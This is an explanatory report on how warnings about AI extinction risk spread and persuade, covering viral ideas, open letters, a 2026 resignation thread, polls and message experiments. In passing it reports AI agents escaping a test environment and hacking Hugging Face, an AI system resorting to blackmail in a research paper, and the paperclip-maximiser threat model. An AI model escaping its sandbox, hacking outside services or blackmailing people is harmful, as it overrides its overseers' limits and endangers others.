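Three ideas discussed on LessWrong are now familiar to many people who have never visited the forum. The oldest is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI system that Bostrom described in 2003. Its only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything into them, including people. It does this without hating them, because it can use their atoms. In 2017 a popular browser game let players take the role of the AI.

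Most people who repeat the paperclip story take it as a warning against careless instructions. The deeper worry is that developers may not get to choose an AI's goal at all, and that training could leave it pursuing something as worthless as tiny squiggles. LessWrong's reference page now uses the name "squiggle maximizer" for this reason, but this more accurate version is much less well known.

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) connects the term to a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. The term reduces a long argument to one number that people can compare in casual conversation. But two people who both say 10 percent may still disagree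 completely if one means extinction by 2040 and the other means any permanent loss of human control.

Roko's basilisk began as a LessWrong post in 2010. A user named Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it, so that hearing the idea put a reader in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. The ban gave journalists a better story than the argument alone, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* introduced it to general readers. The ban probably helped the idea spread, though a story about a machine that punishes people for not helping it might have spread anyway.

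Most technical arguments stayed with specialists, even when they were published with something popular. *AI 2027* came with detailed forecasts supporting its story, and the writer Steve Newman objected that a single bottleneck in AI research could prevent the 250-fold acceleration assumed in the forecasts. This dispute, one of the most important about the scenario, took place mainly in blog posts and comment threads, while millions of people watched a video about the scenario.

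### Why some pieces travelled

None of the five factors people usually use to explain these successes was present every time: brevity, a vivid story, credible backers, a triggering event and a clear request.

| Piece | Measured reach | Short? | Vivid story? | Prominent backers? | Fresh trigger? | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | 30,000+ signatures in a year | No | No | Yes | GPT-4 | Six-month pause by labs |
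| Extinction statement, 2023 | 350 signatures at launch | Yes | No | Yes | GPT-4 | None specific |
| The Elders' letter, 2024 | 2,672 signatures | No | No | Yes | No | Action by world leaders |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 8.9 million views of one video | No | Yes | A few | No | None specific |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Number 7 on a bestseller list | No | Partly | A few | No | Worldwide halt |
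| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | 134,015 signatures | Yes | No | Yes | No | Prohibition with conditions |

The Future of Life Institute co-organised a letter with the Elders, a group of former world leaders, about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. It collected about a fiftieth as many signatures as the Superintelligence Statement, so prominent names alone are not enough to attract signatures on that scale. The institute may have promoted the two letters very differently, so the gap does not reliably show the effect of wording or subject.

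A good story isn't enough to reach a wide audience either. Kokotajlo's 2021 post was also a year-by-year account of the future, but it seems to have stayed largely within the forum. By 2025 he had worked at OpenAI, he had a professional storyteller and a polished website, and his readers had used ChatGPT. These changes coincided, so their effects are hard to separate. Readers' experience with ChatGPT was probably the most important, since everything in the table came after its release.

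The best evidence that the story in *AI 2027* itself drew viewers is that different video makers got unusual results with it. 80,000 Hours notes that a BBC World Service video about it was an outlier success for that channel, and that one by the YouTuber Mithuna did 8.1 times as well as her average. 80,000 Hours put a similar amount of work into its own second video, about an episode in which Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and it drew 2.7 million views. The online celebrity Hank Green told his followers to watch that one twice, with no obvious effect on the view count.

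These comparisons come from people explaining their own success, and people whose videos fail seldom publish an analysis. The song experiment is another reason for caution, because early luck can make one of several good pieces famous.

Brevity probably does more to recruit signatories than to attract readers, because each added sentence gives an eminent person something else to object to. A message seems able to spread without a clear request, but the lack of one may matter once people want to act. In the comments on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one viewer described feeling dread and having nothing to do, and asked for practical steps. The video's makers wrote that they wanted viewers to do something but weren't sure what. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI have tried to offer such steps.

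Reaching more people also did little to make AI a top public concern. In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project predicted that only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, even after AI with advanced hacking abilities had arrived. It noted that climate change had just scored 1 percent.

### The hype and distraction criticisms

Some critics regard talk of extinction as advertising. They argue that it makes AI products sound powerful, which interests investors, and that executives who talk about dangers in the distant future may face fewer questions about the present. Other critics object that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big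 bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the hype argument into two steps: warnings increase investment, and that investment draws attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the fear followed. It also questions whether more investment must distract from present harms. But it grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well draw attention away from those harms.

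The history above counts against the stronger version of the charge, because the argument is older than the companies that supposedly benefit from it, and its strongest advocates want those companies to stop. But a company can still profit from a warning it did not invent, and signing the 2023 statement required almost nothing of the executives.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All participants except a control group saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone.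 Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have.

The headlines about AI catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second rise was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypotheses. If people had a fixed supply of worry, these ratings should have fallen. Participants in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

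In the second experiment, however, the catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The earlier drop was therefore probably noise, but a small effect on this one measure remains possible.

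Five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants came from an online survey panel rather than a random sample of the public. The main measures also let people raise one rating without lowering another, whereas research budgets and committee hearing schedules force trade-offs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that claim would require tracking what funders and regulators dropped as they took up extinction risk.

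## The resignation post of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who was 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from a huge body of text. Two days later his first post had more than 150 million views. Several well-known researchers had left AI companies between 2023 and early 2026 and warned the public about where the technology was heading, but none of their resignation posts drew nearly as large an audience.

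### The first five days

In the first of seven posts published together, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Most of the headlines came from his claim in the third post that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and expressed fear in private. He also tried to explain why people at both companies kept building AI. He thought many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

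X encodes the time of posting in each post's number, so much of that evening can be reconstructed to the minute. Coxon's first post went up at 5:04 p.m. Pacific time. Eighteen minutes earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive story quoting him, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the episode. Within 15 minutes of Coxon's first post, three accounts that cover AI policy had shared the thread.

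At 6:27 p.m., Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". At 11:18 p.m., Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

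By 12:33 a.m. Pacific time, morning in Europe, the technology site The Next Web had published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). At 3:04 a.m., *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presented the three statements as a joint warning from inside the company. Most Americans who heard about the post at breakfast would therefore have heard about Hubinger's reply too.

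On September 9 Coxon gave interviews, and more researchers spoke up. Joe Benton of Anthropic called his account "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and two OpenAI safety staff members said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down.

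Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

On September 13 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, but Amodei had published an essay the day before the interview saying that AI companies should pace themselves without halting training.

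### What a view counts

X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen. The user may scroll past without reading it, and someone who sees the post three times can add three views. Several news reports treated views as people. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), for example, said the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The post had 169 million views by September 13. If each viewer saw it three times on average, those views would have come from about 56 million people, spread over many countries.

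The number also covers only the first post, which does not mention extinction. Someone who only glanced at that post learned that a researcher had quit Anthropic and thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. They had to open the thread or see a news story about it to find the claim that AI could kill everyone.

The post got most of its views quickly, as with the bursts of conversation about AI on Bluesky. It had over 115 million views on September 9, more than two-thirds of its total on September 13. It passed 150 million on September 10, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

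### Why this warning spread

Two earlier posts are good comparisons because they said nearly the same thing. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

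Coxon's post spread further than Sharma's even though a smaller share of its views led to reposts. Sharma's post got about 5,000 reposts in those 48 hours, or five for every thousand views. By September 13 Coxon's had 164,000, or about one for every thousand. Repost rates probably fall when a post moves beyond its author's natural audience, so the lower rate doesn't prove that Coxon's message was less compelling. It does suggest that large accounts, news coverage and X's recommendations supplied much of the audience, which fits the earlier finding that an item's popularity on Twitter depended mostly on the size of its largest broadcast.

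People have offered several more specific explanations, and the timeline rules some of them out.

**Giving up equity.** Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. This made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He didn't mention the Anthropic shares he gave up in his posts. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed this on September 9, the post already had over 115 million views. Giving up the shares may have helped people trust him, but it can explain little of the initial spread.

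Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability. Hubinger gave the 10 percent figure 83 minutes later, and it made an easy headline for reporters. Numbers alone had not had this effect before. Geoffrey Hinton, who was far better known than either of them, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent after he left Google in 2023.

**Confirmation by colleagues.** paddo prefers this explanation. Senior people at the company had mostly kept quiet after earlier resignations. This time Hubinger, who was responsible for solving the problem, agreed in public that his employer had no plan to solve it, which turned one man's accusation into something closer to an admission. His reply came early enough to matter, though he may have replied partly because the post was already spreading.

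The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private belief once they see others doing so. This resembles Granovetter's thresholds, and Coxon's remark about private fear fits it well. But the belief was less private than the term implies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders had said AI was entering a frightening phase.

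**Press coverage.** Coxon had arranged the *Wall Street Journal* story in advance, which some critics took as evidence of a covert campaign. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon also asked safety advocates to share the thread, which he considers normal practice. On the same day, by coincidence or design, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*. The early story in a national newspaper probably helped the thread a great deal, though many exclusives get little attention.

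**The audience was ready.** In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the incident and AI's recent breakthroughs had dried the ground out. Lichtenberg gives more weight to the backlash against data centres, which had turned many Americans against the industry since Sharma's post in February.

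The July letter helps test the last few explanations. It came after the escape, and far more insiders signed it than endorsed Coxon's thread, yet it did not draw a comparable response. Insider agreement and a worried public were therefore not enough on their own. The letter did not center on a person who had given something up, it had no blunt sentence about people dying, and its request for tools to pace development was hard to get excited about. But the public also had less time to absorb the July incident before the letter than before Coxon's post, which may explain part of the difference.

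Some of the difference was probably luck. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. It can also start with something trivial, such as which large account happened to share a post first. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would spread. A primed audience, a prepared news story and quick agreement from insiders made a large response much more likely, but nobody could have used them to predict 150 million views.

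### Dismissals and the missing remedy

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was the most senior official to dismiss the warning. He described the reaction as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He was hardly neutral on matters involving Anthropic. The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, that the two sides were in court, and that the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere.

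Some researchers outside the big companies accepted that Coxon was sincere but thought he was wrong. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He argues that AI systems will speed up research less than insiders expect, because human decisions and limited computing resources will still hold it back. He also thinks working inside these companies distorts people's judgment. If so, agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it appears, because their shared surroundings may lead them to the same mistakes. One of his readers replied that the Hugging Face attack had already shown a serious loss of control without self-improving AI.

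The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus also rejected the prediction. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks, including false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported allegation that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus valued the thread as testimony about what people inside the companies believe, which seems the right way to read it. Coxon and Hubinger were well placed to report their colleagues' fears, but a widely shared fear of extinction is still a judgment about the future, and Hubinger presented his 10 percent as a personal estimate.

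Another complaint was that the post frightened people without telling them what to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) writes that a friend who covers arts and culture asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse, and that Coxon's thread offered no answer. The thread contained no documents or examples of misconduct that a regulator could act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and predicted that the resulting fear would lead to "terrible policy".

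The complaint is partly unfair, because Coxon did suggest two remedies. In the sixth post, he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, and in the seventh he urged researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions". But the first suggestion is brief and tentative, and the second is addressed to a few thousand people. Coxon didn't ask the millions of others who saw the thread to do anything, and viewers of the *AI 2027* video got no request either. Forlini herself thought the lack of detail had one advantage, because other employees could follow Coxon's example without having to prove specific wrongdoing.

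### Whether opinion moved

Three weeks later, on September 30, Quinnipiac University released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This figure alone can't show that concern rose after the warning, because that requires an earlier answer to the same question or a very similar one.

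Neither of the two available comparisons shows a jump. In the September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. The result was nearly the same when Quinnipiac University asked the question for a poll released on March 30, and views were already becoming more negative then.

The second comparison is about the speed of AI development. In a poll conducted from May 29 to June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A month after Coxon's post, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64 percent in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The polls differed slightly in wording and methods, which could hide a small change but probably not a large one.

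Polls about extinction are harder to compare because their wording differs. YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with, because a technology can threaten human survival without causing extinction.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
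| YouGov | November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30, 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | May 29 to June 1, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 65% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Released October 8, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

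Much of the 30-point increase in fear of extinction across the first four rows, which cover little over a year, could come from the change of question. Even a real rise would have several possible causes, since the July incident, the companies' own warnings and Coxon's post all came within about two months. National polls also combine people who saw the post with people who never heard of it, so they could easily miss a strong effect on a small group.

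The clearest change in the polls is among liberals, and it took place over more than a few weeks. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals went from 3 points less likely than conservatives to be concerned to 17 points more likely, almost entirely because liberals changed their minds.

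One plausible reason is that President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI development, and people often take cues from politicians they support or dislike. But many conservatives are also worried about AI in general. In YouGov's poll from late spring, 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 71 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of independents. Ortutay and Sanders also found that people in both parties worried about the pace, and few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. A campaign about pace or human control could therefore still appeal to both sides, while one about extinction now starts with a more liberal audience.

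### Slowing down, stopping and voting

Americans who want companies to change course mostly prefer slowing down to stopping. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47 percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support for a permanent ban is presumably lower, since that 30 percent chose a conditional pause. Many more people, 86 percent, supported a milder proposal to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

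Asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent shared Coxon's fear of AI agents doing so on their own. About 8 in 10 adults told the AP-NORC pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job.

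All of these questions named AI, so they measure concern rather than salience. Salience was very low before the post. In a survey of 3,008 voters that The Argument, a political magazine, ran from May 29 to June 3, about a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent placed AI among their two most important issues. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, worried that only a crisis would make AI a higher priority for voters.

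Coxon's post does not seem to have been that crisis, since the figure in Gallup's open question was 1 percent in both August and September. But some of the September interviews may have taken place before the post, and rounding could hide a small increase.

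## Experiments on what changes people's minds about AI risk

Experiments that randomly assign people to read a warning can show whether the warning changes minds, which the polls after Coxon's post could not. Several studies of AI warnings are not randomized, and the randomized ones do not all measure the same thing.

### Raising the perceived risk

Reading a single article can make people rate AI as more dangerous. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to be in a control group. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

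Participants then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 percent chose the top rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share choosing the bottom rating was a third of the control group's. Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses and so asks readers to treat the results with caution. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences.

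Arguments alone seem to change people's minds much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, read one short argument, and then estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the rest kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent.

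One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The poll presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Some of the movement in such polls is evidently noise, particularly when people answer with a slider and cannot remember where they left it.

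*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a much larger change among the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

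Most of that 20-point rise comes from the answer format. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median answer moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", the smallest possible increase. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement in 2023, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. People who attend a weekday evening talk about AI extinction risk are probably more open to the argument than those who don't, so the result is a poor guide to how the general public would respond.

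There was also no control group, such as people who attended a different talk on AI. Some answers might have changed after any hour spent thinking about the subject. Some people may have wanted to please the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them completed the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave or ignore the second survey, the results for the 89 overstate the change. Still, 29 rises against 6 falls is too lopsided to be chance, so the event probably shifted some people's views, but by much less than the headline figure implies.

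Newcomers to the topic changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, and the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so the hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known.

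Earlier before-and-after studies have the same weakness. In Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 Americans and Dutch people read or watched news items about existential risk from AI, and their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles. In Wilson's study, people read about catastrophic risks for about three minutes, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned. This evidence is even weaker, because people were judging their own change of mind right after reading something meant to change it.

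### From worry to support for rules

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may still oppose a law to regulate it. In Johanna's experiment, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers found that article more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work, which may explain the higher support.

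Support for a six-month pause in some AI development, however, rose most after the fearful article, and people who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. A campaign for an AI regulator may therefore need to persuade people that regulators can succeed, while a campaign for a halt may need them to be afraid. Both the fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but Johanna did not check whether they did.

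Another common approach is to make a distant danger feel personal. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* on two subjects other than AI risk. Participants wrote a story with an AI system about their own lives after cuts to science funding (in an experiment with 1,007 people) or after a cyberattack on satellites (in one with 894). Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the danger feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the science experiment and 0.38 in the satellite experiment. But it shifted policy attitudes by only 0.16 standard deviations on science funding, compared with 0.54 on satellites. The researchers had improved their attitude questions for the satellite experiment, which may account for part of the gap. The science result suggests that people can feel a danger is close without changing their views much about what to do.

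People can also support a rule without accepting the most alarming argument for it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes tests held in July and August with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts about AI risk. They supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

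### Choosing between messages

The strongest evidence against leading with extinction comes from *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested which messages might get people to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

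Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did very well and were the most consistent. Extinction was the lowest-scoring theme overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method is good at ranking messages but cannot show how many people any of them would persuade to act, because someone willing to act on all 18 messages and someone willing to act on none could give identical answers. There was no control group, and nobody had the chance to sign a real petition. The focus groups also gave the researchers a reason to doubt their winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

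Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction performed poorly: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. Johanna's results count somewhat against the first explanation, since the article most likely to make readers defensive increased perceived risk and support for a pause the most.

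### Why the results appear to conflict

The Harvard survey and the message test are compatible, even though the first seems to show that extinction warnings work well and the second that they work badly. An extinction warning can raise a woman's estimate of the danger from 5 to 10 percent, but she may still find her daughter's job prospects a better reason to write to her senator.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main outcome |
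|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Randomly assigned control group | Perceived risk and support for policies |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Each person's earlier answer, and a dummy argument | Estimated probability |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Other messages | Which message seemed most compelling |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Each person's earlier answer | Estimated probability |
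| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | An earlier version of the script | Reactions to a script |

Johanna's is the best of these designs for finding out whether a warning changes opinions. None of the five measured political action.

### Messengers and counter-messages

Campaigners often quote AI executives who admit that their own products are dangerous. In July, Engagious tested warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping a test and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

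A real incident may well persuade people who distrust executives, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script for the August version. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The firm doesn't report scores or the number of participants, so the size of the effect is unclear.

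The argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven tested in the AI Impacts poll. One reader suggested that it reassured many respondents, because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 percent, while respondents' own initial estimates averaged 24 percent.

Sometimes it hardly matters who delivers a message about AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to a positive or negative message about AI and the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. The choice of messenger affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI features. This doesn't rule out larger differences between other messengers, such as a chief executive and an employee who has just resigned.

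The same experiment also tested optimistic messages, which reduced support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The negative messages increased support by 5.4 points.

Rebuttals may reduce concern about AI risk more than optimistic messages do. In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Estimates rose overall in two later rounds without counterarguments. The first round was very small and the rounds differed in other ways, but the results suggest that campaigners' warnings may be less persuasive once an opponent has replied.

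Many people do not believe the industry's reassurances about AI. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 67 percent of Americans distrusted government and technology leaders who say AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 26 percent trusted them. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy.

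Some opponents instead attack the people who warn about AI risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump call AI safety campaigners "doomers", and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. None of the experiments above tested whether such attacks work.

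### How long effects last

Johanna, AI Impacts, and Kestin and Soares all asked their questions soon after people had read or heard the warning, so their results don't show whether changes in opinion lasted. A change that fades within a week is of little use to a campaign if the vote is months away. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure duration either, though it cites earlier research in which about half of measured effects lasted.

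The closest evidence comes from conversations with AI systems on subjects other than AI risk. *Durable attitude change using active processing* reports that most attitude changes lasted a week, whichever kind of argument the system used. After seven weeks, only arguments told as stories still had an effect. A scenario like *AI 2027* could therefore plausibly stay with people longer than a list of reasons would. But a conversation takes more effort than watching a video, and that effort may help a change last.

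### What videos reach and cost

If effects fade, a campaign has to repeat its message, so the cost of reaching people matters. Reaching people through an established channel is far easier than building an audience. The videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

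Small changes to a video's title can also affect how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said his video about an AI system resorting to blackmail did poorly until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. He had found the murder detail deep in the research paper the video was about, but the story shows how competition for views rewards the most lurid detail.

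Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels by the minutes of attention they bought. Their formula is:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qₐ × Q_f × Q_m

Qₐ is the importance of the audience, Q_f is how well the video conveys its message, and Q_m is how closely that message matches the funder's. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 viewing minutes per dollar after adjusting for these three factors. The researchers estimated that a dollar spent on YouTube promotion would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes.

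The comparison makes the channels look better than they are, because the three quality scores are personal judgments and can multiply a result many times over. Some of the data were also wrong. One creator replied that correcting the viewing and cost figures would raise their score from 18 to 389.

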